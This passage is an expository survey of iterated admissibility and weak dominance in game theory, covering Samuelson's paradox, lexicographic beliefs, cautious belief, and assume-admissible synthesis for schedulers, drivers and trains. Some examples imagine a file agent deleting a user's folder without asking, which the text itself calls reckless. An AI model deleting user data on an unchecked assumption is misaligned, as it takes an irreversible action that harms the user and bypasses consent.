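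*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction in its instructions for classifying people's explanations. The paper studies guessing games, in which players typically choose a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who says that numbers above 66 make no sense is using dominance, but a player who guesses 33 because they expect an average of 50 is not. The guess alone could suggest that the second player carried out two rounds of removal, because 33 survives exactly two rounds, which lower the top of the range to 67 and then to 44.

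Tests in which one action is dominant give more direct evidence. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) ran an auction 30 times with each of two models, using rules under which no bid can do better than bidding what the item is worth to the bidder. The winning bid was truthful in all 30 runs with llama-4-scout-17b but in only one with llama-3.1-8b-instant, whose bids ranged from 75 to 100 for an item worth 90. The item still went to the right bidder every time. This is typical of weakly dominated choices, which often do no worse than the dominant one and so give a learner little reason to drop them.

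Large games are a separate difficulty. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), models failed on games with about twelve actions, probably because of the complexity of the calculation. The paper ruled out answer length as the cause by adding dominated actions to small games, which makes the answer longer without making the game that remains after their removal any harder.

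### Discarding options because others will reason the same way

An agent can safely delete its own strictly dominated actions without knowing anything about the other agents. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares this to action masking, the practice of hiding useless actions from a learning agent. It warns against masking weakly dominated actions, because each is still a best response to some behavior of the other agents. If agents remove weakly dominated actions anyway, they should at least agree on the order or remove them all at once. Otherwise they can end up with a payoff of 0 each, as in the game with T, M and B.

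Removing the other agents' options is riskier, since it treats a prediction as a certainty. In the example with the backup agent, the first agent should delete a folder without asking only if the probability that the user needs it and no other copy exists is below 1/51, or about 2 percent. Suppose the user needs half of all folders, and the backup agent skips 5 percent of them even though copying is always its better option. That probability is then 2.5 percent, so the first agent should ask. Error rates can be much higher than 5 percent. In the auction, one of the models missed the dominant bid in 29 of 30 runs.

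The required confidence can be even higher when a wrong guess leads to a large loss. In the three-action Diamond in the Rough, A can guarantee a payoff of 2 by playing 2, or play 3 and get either 3 or −100. Playing 3 has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that B plays 1 is below 1/103. B faces a similar choice between its actions 2 and 3, and needs to be almost as sure that A will play 3.

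Stopping a round early therefore lowers A's payoff by only 1 point, but it can lower B's by much more. If A reasons like Sonnet and stops one step short, it plays action 2 and gets 2 points. If B has counted on A to finish and plays action 3, B loses 100 points. An agent that expects others to reason as far as it does should check how they have behaved, and keep an option such as B's action 2, which gives B 2 points whether or not A takes the last step.

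## What players must believe for repeated removal to make sense

Removing weakly dominated strategies round by round depends on two beliefs that seem to conflict. An agent avoids a weakly dominated strategy because its opponent might do anything, including the one thing that would make that strategy worse. In the next round, the agent stops considering some of the opponent's strategies because it expects the opponent to avoid dominated strategies too. Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, showed that these beliefs can contradict each other. (The paper appeared in a journal in 1992.)

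This example adapts one of Samuelson's games to the disk-space problem. Suppose the user needs the folder and has forbidden the file agent to delete anything, so the file agent can only ask or leave the folder alone. A backup agent decides whether to copy the folder. Copying is worthwhile if the file agent leaves the folder alone, but wasted effort if it asks, because the user will then look after the folder. The file agent's payoff comes first.

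| | Copy | Skip |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Leave | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ask weakly dominates Leave, so the file agent asks. The backup agent can work this out, so it skips. But if the file agent knows that the backup agent will skip, it expects 0 from both Ask and Leave and no longer has a reason to rule out Leave. If the file agent might choose Leave, the backup agent has a reason to copy, and if the backup agent might copy, the file agent again has a reason to rule out Leave.

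The reasoning never settles, so it can't be common knowledge in this game that both agents follow the admissibility rule. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Samuelson's argument assumes that an agent rules out a strategy only when it is dominated given what the agent knows. The contradiction would disappear if agents could also rule out strategies for other reasons, but Samuelson wanted to know what admissibility implies by itself.

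Iterated admissibility does give an answer here, Ask and Skip, because it never restores a strategy it has removed. But a strategy removed early, like Leave, may no longer be dominated given what the players know at the end. Hillas and Samet (2014) blame this problem on the removal process, not on the idea that rational players avoid weakly dominated strategies. Strict dominance doesn't have this problem, because a strictly dominated strategy stays dominated after later removals.

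Samuelson found a similar problem in games where both players have a dominant strategy. Suppose each player's dominant strategy does no better than the alternative when the other player also uses a dominant strategy. If each player knew the other would use one, neither would have a dominance reason to avoid the alternative.

### Beliefs with a fallback

Most attempts to resolve the conflict let an agent treat a strategy as possible but infinitely unlikely. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, represent such beliefs by an ordered list of probability distributions over the opponent's strategies, called a lexicographic probability system. The agent compares its own strategies by their expected utility under the first distribution, and uses each later distribution only to break ties left by the earlier ones.

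Suppose the file agent's first theory is that the backup agent will certainly skip, and its second is that it will certainly copy. Ask and Leave both yield 0 under the first theory. Under the second, Ask yields 2 and Leave yields 0, so the file agent asks. If the backup agent's first theory is that the file agent will ask, it skips. Each agent's first theory is then correct, and the file agent still has a reason to avoid Leave because it hasn't entirely ruled out copying.

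An agent whose theories together cover every strategy of its opponent never chooses a weakly dominated strategy. In a finite game, one can combine these theories into an ordinary full-support belief, with weights on the later theories so small that the agent's chosen strategy is still best.

But this kind of caution is weaker than giving an event a small ordinary probability. Suppose asking lowers the file agent's payoff by 0.01 if the backup agent skips. Leave is then better under the first theory, so the agent never consults the second. An agent that gave copying a probability of 1 percent would still ask, since it would expect to gain 0.02 and lose about 0.01.

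### Assuming that the other player is rational

Brandenburger and colleagues used these beliefs in 2008 to work out what players must think of each other for repeated removal to make sense. They call a player rational if its theories together rule nothing out and its strategy is best under them. A rational player can't be certain, in the usual sense, that its opponent is rational, because at least one of its theories must allow for the opponent's irrational strategies. But it can "assume" that the opponent is rational, meaning it considers this infinitely more likely than the alternative.

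More precisely, a player assumes an event if

- every theory up to some point in the list gives the event probability 1;
- every later theory gives it probability 0;
- every significant part of the event has positive probability under some theory.

A player can assume an event without assuming a weaker event that follows from it. Suppose the file agent's first theory is that the backup agent skips, and its second is that the backup agent is equally likely to copy to disk or online. The file agent then assumes that the backup agent skips, but not that it "skips or copies to disk", because the second theory gives that weaker event a probability of one half.

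Players can also assume things about each other's assumptions. At the first level, a player is rational and assumes the other is too. At the second, it also assumes the other is at the first level, and so on. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that, if the space of possible beliefs is rich enough, the strategies players can choose at level m are exactly those that survive m + 1 rounds of removal.

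The richness condition concerns the players' types. A player's type specifies its theories about the other player's strategy and type. A space of types is complete if it contains a type for every list of theories that rules nothing out, and at least one type whose list does rule something out. The theorem requires this last type because a cautious player should allow for the possibility that its opponent isn't cautious.

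### What happens when some beliefs are missing

The following game, an example from *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (Catonini and De Vito, 2023), shows why the space of beliefs matters. Ann can stay out, or join Bob in a game where they both do better if they pick the same letter. Bob picks a letter without seeing what Ann does. Ann's payoff is listed first.

| | Bob picks X | Bob picks Y |
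|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Join for X | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Join for Y | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Joining for Y never gives Ann more than 1, so staying out strictly dominates it. Once Ann drops joining for Y, X weakly dominates Y for Bob, because his choice matters only if she joins for X. Once Bob drops Y, Ann does best by joining for X, so repeated removal leads to payoffs of 3 for Ann and 1 for Bob.

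But now suppose there is only one possible type of Ann, whose first theory is that Bob picks Y, and only one type of Bob. Ann stays out. Bob's first theory is that she stays out, in which case his choice makes no difference, so he consults his second theory. If his second theory is that she joins for Y, he picks Y. Each assumes that the other is rational, that the other assumes this too, and so on at every level. Joining for X and joining for Y are both irrational for the only possible type of Ann, so Bob can consider joining for Y the more likely of the two.

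Adding a type of Ann that expects Bob to pick X changes this. Joining for X is rational for this type, while joining for Y isn't rational for any type. If Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he must consider joining for X infinitely more likely than joining for Y, so he picks X. A rich space of types contains every belief that could make a strategy rational, so Bob can't dismiss joining for X as a mistake.

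Brandenburger and colleagues also describe what happens in other spaces. If both players satisfy every level at once, the strategies they can choose always form a self-admissible set. This is a set of strategies for each player that meets three conditions:

- No strategy in it is weakly dominated in the full game.
- No strategy in it is weakly dominated when the opponent is limited to the opponent's part of the set.
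- If a lottery over a player's strategies always gives that player the same payoff as a strategy in the set, the set also contains every strategy in the lottery.

Conversely, for every self-admissible set there is some space of types in which the players choose exactly the strategies in that set. Ann and Bob's game has three nonempty self-admissible sets.

| Ann | Bob | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Join for X | X | 3, 1 |
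| Stay out | Y | 2, 2 |
| Stay out | X or Y | 2, 2 |

Repeated removal produces only the first. The other two can arise when experience or convention has ruled out certain beliefs, for instance if everyone knows that people in Ann's position never expect Bob to pick X. So two agents can reason flawlessly about each other and still not reach the outcome of repeated removal.

### Why the levels can't go on forever

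The theorem of Brandenburger and colleagues covers any finite number of levels. They also prove that no pair of players can satisfy every level at once if three conditions hold:

- the space of types is complete;
- it is continuous, meaning roughly that similar types hold similar beliefs;
- at least one player's own choice can affect that player's payoff.

This is because a list of theories is finite. In such a space, each level excludes some types that the previous one allowed, even after the levels have stopped excluding strategies. To assume that the opponent satisfies every level, a player would have to consider each level infinitely more likely than what it excludes, and each level would require another theory. A player with ten theories can do this for at most nine levels. In the game with only one type of each player, the levels never exclude anything new, so two theories are enough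 for Ann.

Despite this result, players can still complete the procedure in a particular finite game. Ann and Bob's game takes three rounds, so reaching the second level is enough. But the number of levels needed varies from game to game, so the theorem doesn't give a single condition that leads to the final strategies in every game.

Barelli and Galanis (2010), in *Admissibility and Event-Rationality*, took the impossibility to suggest that repeated removal requires players to know something about each other in advance. Keisler and Lee (2023), in *Common Assumption of Rationality*, later showed that the impossibility depends on continuity. For every finite game in which at least one player has a choice, they construct a complete but discontinuous space where players can satisfy every level. Players who do so choose exactly the strategies that survive repeated removal.

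Keisler and Lee also prove that any such space has a continuous counterpart with the same beliefs about strategies, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. The levels are therefore incompatible because of how much caution assuming an event requires, not because of the players' beliefs. The required caution differs because the types that count as similar determine which parts of an event are significant. However, their space depends on the game, and they leave open whether one space could work for all games with the same strategies.

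### Weaker requirements

Other researchers changed what a player has to believe. Under Yang's weak assumption (2015), as Catonini and De Vito describe it, a player's theories must cover every strategy consistent with an event, but no longer every significant part of the event. Players can then satisfy every level even in continuous spaces.

Catonini and De Vito's own notion, cautious belief, is weaker still. A player cautiously believes an event if all its theories up to some point give the event probability 1 and together cover every strategy consistent with it. Later theories may give the event some probability, whereas assumption requires them to give it none. A cautious player must also consider every strategy of its opponent, but not every belief the opponent might hold.

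This solves the problem of running out of theories. If two levels allow the same strategies, cautiously believing the stricter one implies cautiously believing the other. A player therefore needs a new theory only when a level excludes another strategy, and a finite game has only finitely many strategies to exclude. Catonini and De Vito prove that players can satisfy every level at once, and that the strategies they choose are exactly those that survive repeated removal.

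Their result requires a different kind of richness, in which the space represents every pattern of beliefs about beliefs that can occur in a finite space of types. A complete space contains every belief about its own types but may still lack some of these patterns. For any finite game in which each player has at least two strategies, Catonini and De Vito construct a complete space where players can't satisfy every level of cautious belief. In spaces that aren't rich, self-admissible sets again describe what players can do.

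Cautious belief also works when everyone is certain that everyone else is cautious, so it suits a group of agents that all openly run the same cautious software better than the 2008 theorem, which requires players to allow for opponents who aren't cautious.

Halpern and Pass (2018), in *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, use ordinary probabilities instead. At each level, a player is certain that the others meet the previous level's conditions and gives positive probability to every strategy consistent with that. The result holds in every space of beliefs, including finite ones. But players still give zero probability to strategies removed in earlier rounds, so the approach doesn't resolve Samuelson's conflict. Once the file agent is certain that the backup agent will skip, Leave is as good as Ask, and the definition excludes Leave only because it also requires a strategy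 to pass every earlier level.

In their 2019 paper, Halpern and Pass concede this and give the player fallback beliefs. All it knows is that the others meet level k, or if they don't, that they meet level k − 1, and so on down to level 0, which allows every strategy. "All it knows" means that the player also treats as possible every strategy consistent with each description, so it never rules out a strategy entirely. Their first version of this idea uses lists of theories, and their second uses very small ordinary probabilities.

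Ann and Bob's game shows how small these probabilities must be. If Ann stays out, Bob's choice makes no difference. If she joins for X, picking X earns him 1 point more than picking Y. If she joins for Y, picking X earns him 3 points less. He should pick X if he thinks Ann is more than three times as likely to join for X as for Y. That holds if, for example, he gives every strategy that could be rational for Ann at least a 1 percent chance and all the irrational ones together at most 0.1 percent.

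| Approach | Form of belief | Can every level hold at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Brandenburger and colleagues | ranked theories | not in a complete, continuous space |
| Keisler and Lee | ranked theories | yes, in a discontinuous space built for the game |
| Yang | ranked theories | yes, in a suitable continuous space |
| Catonini and De Vito | ranked theories | yes, if the space represents enough patterns of belief |
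| Halpern and Pass, with a fallback | ranked theories or small probabilities | not if at least two players have dominated strategies |

The fallback version can't satisfy every level because the levels contradict each other. If Bob knows only that Ann is rational, he must allow for some strategies that she would avoid at a higher level.

### Whether an agent should follow the procedure

These theorems describe which beliefs lead to repeated removal, but they don't show that an agent should hold them. Different attitudes can also lead to the same behavior. The supplement to *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) discusses a model by Ewerhart in which players reach the same strategies by being aggressive instead of cautious. These players assign zero probability to an opponent's strategy unless they can prove that the opponent might use it.

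An agent deciding whether to follow the procedure has to ask whether its opponent makes mistakes much less often than it makes unexpected but rational choices. Suppose Ann is a program that stays out 99 percent of the time and otherwise malfunctions, joining for X or Y with equal probability. Bob can be 99.5 percent sure that she won't choose her only irrational strategy, but he should still pick Y, which earns him three times as much on average as X when she joins. Repeated removal leads him to pick X, on the assumption that she joined deliberately to get 3. The result about burning money also depends on a player assuming that the other's unexpected choice was deliberate.

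Börgers (1994), in *Weak Dominance and Approximate Common Knowledge*, shows what an agent can conclude without ranking unlikely events. If players maximize expected utility, rule nothing out, and are nearly certain of this about each other at every level, they can remove all weakly dominated strategies once, and after that only strictly dominated ones. In Ann and Bob's game, this removes only joining for Y, so Bob may still pick either letter. Samuelson likewise suggested reconsidering common knowledge rather than admissibility, because many arguments that rely on common knowledge are counterintuitive.

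The ranked theories that justify further rounds of removal can also make an agent reckless. In the previous section's example, the file agent can delete the folder, and the backup agent always does better by copying. The file agent's first theory is therefore that any folder the user needs has been copied, so it deletes the folder. In its second theory, the folder is the only copy, but the agent uses that theory only to break ties, so it ignores the potential loss, however large.

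## Verifying systems in which every agent avoids dominated strategies

A component that assumes only that the others avoid dominated strategies relies on a single round of removal. It has to know their goals, but not what they believe about each other. Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur (2015), in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis*, turned this assumption into a rule for building systems whose components have separate goals. Under the rule, each component's strategy must meet two conditions:

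- it is undominated with respect to the component's own goal;
- it achieves that goal against every combination of undominated strategies of the other components.

The second condition asks for less than a winning strategy, which would also have to succeed against dominated strategies.

### A scheduler and a driver

Their main example has two components, which we can think of as an operating system's scheduler and a device driver. In odd rounds the driver may request task 1, task 2, both or neither. In even rounds the scheduler decides what to run. It must run task 1 either one or three rounds after a request, run task 2 exactly three rounds after a request, and never run both at once. The driver must not repeat a request before the scheduler has run that task, and it must request each task infinitely often. If rᵢ means a request for task i and qᵢ means that the scheduler runs it, the scheduler's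 goal is

G(r₁ → X q₁ ∨ XXX q₁) ∧ G(r₂ → XXX q₂) ∧ G ¬(q₁ ∧ q₂)

and the driver's goal is

G(r₁ → X(¬r₁ W q₁)) ∧ G(r₂ → X(¬r₂ W q₂)) ∧ GF r₁ ∧ GF r₂.

(The operator W means that the left side holds until the right side does, or forever if the right side never does.)

Neither component has a winning strategy. A driver that requests both tasks at every turn soon creates more deadlines than the scheduler can meet. A scheduler that never runs anything prevents the driver from repeating a request, so the driver can't make infinitely many.

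Several earlier rules accept the following agreement as a solution. The driver requests task 1 and the scheduler runs it at once, then the driver requests task 2 and the scheduler runs it three rounds later, and so on forever. If either departs from this exact sequence, the scheduler never runs anything again and the driver requests everything at every turn. So if the driver waits even one extra turn before a request, no task ever runs again.

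One of those rules requires only that the scheduler succeed whenever the driver does, so the sabotage satisfies it by making the driver fail. Another rule requires a Nash equilibrium, in which no component can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The agreement satisfies this rule because the sabotage punishes every change.

The assume-admissible rule rejects the agreement, since sabotage is dominated. A scheduler that ignores a request misses its own deadline, and a driver that repeats a pending request breaks its own goal. The driver's undominated strategies are those that never repeat a pending request and always make a new one eventually. Against all of them, the scheduler can succeed with a simple policy:

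- if requests for both tasks arrived in the previous round, it runs task 1;
- otherwise it runs whichever task has been waiting for three rounds.

Two tasks can't both have been waiting for three rounds, because the scheduler would have run task 1 two rounds earlier.

Many other scheduler strategies also meet both conditions, as do many driver strategies. Brenguier and colleagues prove that any such scheduler strategy works with any such driver strategy. Two teams can therefore write the scheduler and the driver separately, knowing only each other's goals, and one team can later replace its component without telling the other. The scheduler also succeeds with any driver whose strategy is undominated, even if that strategy doesn't meet the other condition.

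The rule sometimes yields no solution even when an agreement exists. In a two-player game in the paper, every strategy of the first player is undominated and one of them makes the second player fail, although the two could succeed together. Avoiding dominated strategies does not prevent a player from making another fail when its own goal is unaffected.

### Why every component must be undominated

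Requiring each strategy to succeed against the others' undominated strategies is not enough, because two components can then each rely on an assumption that the other violates.

In the paper's counterexample, player 1 can take a detour through a position that player 2 controls. Undominated strategies of player 2 would return the game to a position where player 1 can succeed, so a plan that includes the detour passes the test. The detour is still dominated, because player 2 might not cooperate. Player 2 can work out that player 1 never takes the detour if player 1 avoids dominated strategies. Player 2's plan therefore passes the test whatever it does at that position, even if it makes a move that guarantees that both players fail. If the players use these two plans together, both fail.

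When each component's strategy must also be undominated, the joint guarantee follows directly, because every component faces only undominated strategies and its own strategy succeeds against all of them.

### The algorithm

The algorithm works on a finite graph in which one component chooses the next move at each position. Its first steps extend the three-valued test for best-effort strategies to several components.

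1. For each component, it gives every position a value, which is again 1 for guaranteed success, −1 for certain failure and 0 for anything in between.
2. It marks the moves with which a component would lower its own value. An undominated strategy never uses them.
3. It finds each component's help positions. These are positions of value 0 where someone else moves and at least two of the possible moves leave success possible.
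4. It solves one game for each component against all the others together. The component has to play as an undominated strategy would, and it has to reach its goal if the others do the same.

The third step is needed because a component can preserve its value forever and still never use its chances to reach its goal. From positions of value 1, it must reach its goal. If the value stays at 0 forever, it must either reach the goal or pass through help positions infinitely often, as the robot does when it keeps trying the door.

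The paper gives a small example with two positions and a trap. Player 1 moves at the first position, where it can stay, go to the second or enter the trap. Player 2 moves at the second, where it can return to the first or enter the trap. Player 1 wants to visit the second position infinitely often, and player 2 wants to visit the first infinitely often. Neither player can force its own goal, since the other could enter the trap.

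The second step rules out the trap for both players, so player 2 always goes back. Player 1 has no help positions, because only one of player 2's moves leaves player 1 a chance. Staying at the first position forever is therefore dominated. If player 1 always moves on, both players succeed.

For the last step, the algorithm adds a flag to each position that records whether any component has made a marked move and, if so, whether it was the component in question or another. This triples the number of positions. If another component makes such a move first, the component in question no longer has to succeed, but it must continue to play as an undominated strategy would.

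The running time depends on the type of goal. A Büchi goal requires the run to visit at least one position from a given set infinitely often, as both players' goals do in the small example. For such goals, the algorithm runs in polynomial time. A Muller goal specifies which sets of positions may be visited infinitely often, so it can also express conditions such as "if requests keep coming, answers keep coming". Deciding whether a solution exists is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Constructing the strategies can take exponential time.

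These bounds depend on the size of the graph, which can be enormous if the designer starts from formulas, as in the scheduler example. Brenguier and colleagues therefore show how to group positions together and solve a smaller game that underestimates what a component can achieve. Any strategy found this way is valid in the original game, but the method can miss solutions.

The paper leaves a prototype tool for future work and reports no measurements, so the case for the rule consists of proofs and small examples.

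### Dominant strategies for distributed components

A stronger requirement would be that each component use a dominant strategy, but the driver in the scheduler example has none. Suppose one driver repeats its request as soon as the scheduler has run the task, and another waits one more turn. A scheduler could cooperate with either driver and refuse the other, so neither is always at least as good as the other.

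Damm and Finkbeiner used dominant strategies in 2014 for a different problem. As Brenguier and colleagues describe it, a team of components pursues a common goal in a hostile environment, and each component sees only part of what happens. Damm and Finkbeiner's algorithm uses dominant strategies to construct the components one at a time. It may fail to give an answer, because no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind.

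Strategies that are dominant separately may not be dominant together. *Dependency-based Compositional Synthesis (Full Version)* (2020) gives an example with two processes that must each eventually send the other a message. If a process takes the other's behavior as given, it loses nothing by waiting. Either the other's message arrives and the process can reply, or the message never arrives and the team fails anyway. But if both processes wait, neither ever sends its message.

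This can't happen with safety goals, such as never entering a restricted area. For other goals, one remedy is to build the components in sequence, so that each can rely on the dominant behavior of the others. Another is to compare strategies only up to a fixed bound on their delays. *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)* (2022) describes that as impractical, because too small a bound accepts every strategy, while a large one makes synthesis too slow.

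If each process can see everything, the assume-admissible rule solves the message problem. Waiting is undominated, since the other process might send first, but it fails if the other process also waits. Sending immediately succeeds, because the other process can then complete the task alone, and an undominated strategy always succeeds once the process using it can guarantee success.

### Two trains and repeated removal

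*Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2015) describes the assume-admissible rule as roughly the first round of repeatedly removing dominated strategies. Berwanger showed in 2007 that on finite graphs, with goals of the kinds above, the full process ends after finitely many rounds and leaves every player with at least one strategy. Each round removes all dominated strategies at once, so the order of removal doesn't matter.

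Berwanger also pointed out an advantage of undominated strategies over Nash equilibria. When players can only win or lose, an undominated strategy remains undominated from every position it can reach, so it can't include a threat that the player would have no reason to carry out, such as the sabotage in the scheduler's agreement.

The procedure Berwanger suggested could take longer than any fixed tower of exponentials. Brenguier, Raskin and Sassolas (2013), in *The Complexity of Admissibility in Omega-Regular Games*, found a much faster one that tracks values from round to round. Once a position's value for a player becomes 1 or −1, it never changes again, so the number of rounds is at most the number of players times the number of positions. Checking whether every surviving run satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, as is checking all runs of an ordinary system.

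One example is a metro line with six track sections in a ring. Train 1 starts directly ahead of train 2. At each step, train 1 announces whether it will move, train 2 does the same, and then a hostile player may block any train that announced a move. If the trains end up in the same section, they collide and the game stops. Each train's goal is to keep going around the ring, and the hostile player's goal is a collision.

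1. In the first round, the hostile player drops every strategy that passes up a certain collision. If train 2 is directly behind train 1 and has announced a move, the hostile player can always cause one by holding train 1 in place and letting train 2 through.
2. In the second round, train 2 therefore stops announcing a move when it is directly behind train 1.
3. In the third round, train 1 can no longer count on train 2 for any help while it stands still, so it must keep trying to move.

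The fourth round changes nothing. No surviving run contains a collision, even though no player has an explicit goal of avoiding one. A standard check of all possible runs, by contrast, would find that the trains can collide. The trains may still never get around the ring, because the hostile player can block them forever.

This proof depends on the hostile player's goal. If alarms blocked the trains for unrelated reasons, no pattern of alarms would be dominated. Train 2 might then get through after announcing a move directly behind train 1, so the rule would no longer forbid it to try, and a badly timed alarm could cause a collision. In this case, assuming a malicious opponent makes the trains more careful than assuming an indifferent one.

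### Payoffs and simultaneous moves

Assuming that other agents avoid dominated strategies can also raise the payoff an agent can guarantee itself. In an example from *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games*, each player wants a high long-run average payoff. Player 1 can guarantee itself an average of 1 whatever player 2 does. It can also move to a position where player 2 either enters a cycle that gives player 1 an average of 2 or sends the game back. Player 2 can guarantee itself 2 from that position but might get 0 if it sends the game back, so it won't send the game back if it avoids dominated strategies. Under that assumption, player 1 can guarantee itself 2 instead of 1.

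*Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (2017) extends the rule to players who move simultaneously. It reduces the problem to finding a winning strategy in a two-player game where the players don't see everything. When the original players have only partial information, an undominated strategy is guaranteed to exist only for certain goals, as the first section explained. Without one, a component can't meet the rule's first condition.

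### When another component breaks the assumption

Bloem and colleagues list several reasons why components behave in ways a designer did not expect. People write some components by hand, others involve human operators or physical processes, and even a perfect program can suffer a hardware fault.

In the scheduler example, suppose the driver requests task 2 in round 1 and mistakenly repeats the request in round 3. The repeated request does no harm by itself, because the scheduler can run task 2 in rounds 4 and 6. The scheduler must also keep trying after the driver's mistake, since its own strategy has to be undominated. But if the driver also requests task 1 in round 3, the deadlines conflict.

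| Request | Round of request | When the scheduler must run it |
|---|---|---|
| Task 2 | 1 | round 4 |
| Task 2, repeated too early | 3 | round 6 |
| Task 1 | 3 | round 4 or 6 |

The scheduler isn't allowed to run two tasks at once, so it will miss a deadline. Its goal requires it to meet every deadline, so the value is now −1 and every behavior counts as undominated. Avoiding dominated strategies therefore allows the scheduler to ignore all later requests, or even run both tasks together. An attacker who controls the driver can cause this in the driver's first two turns.

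Bloem and colleagues would prefer a system that drops one request after such a conflict and then continues normally. They describe methods that tolerate a limited number of errors, as long as the system then has enough error-free time to recover. To get such behavior from the assume-admissible rule, the designer has to write it into the scheduler's goal.

A wrong description of the driver's goal is harder to notice because it doesn't require any malfunction. Suppose the driver really wants only that task 2 run infinitely often, and doesn't mind repeating requests. Then none of its strategies is dominated, because whenever two of them first make different requests, the scheduler could run task 2 regularly after either request and never after the other. The driver may therefore request both tasks at every turn, and no scheduler can meet those deadlines. The algorithm would have reported that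 no solution exists if the designer had specified this goal, but with the wrong goal it returns a scheduler and a proof that doesn't apply to the real driver.

Part of the scheduler's goal is never to run both tasks at once, and it can achieve this whatever the driver does. A designer who needs that protection can make it a hard constraint and rely on the driver's goal only for meeting the deadlines.
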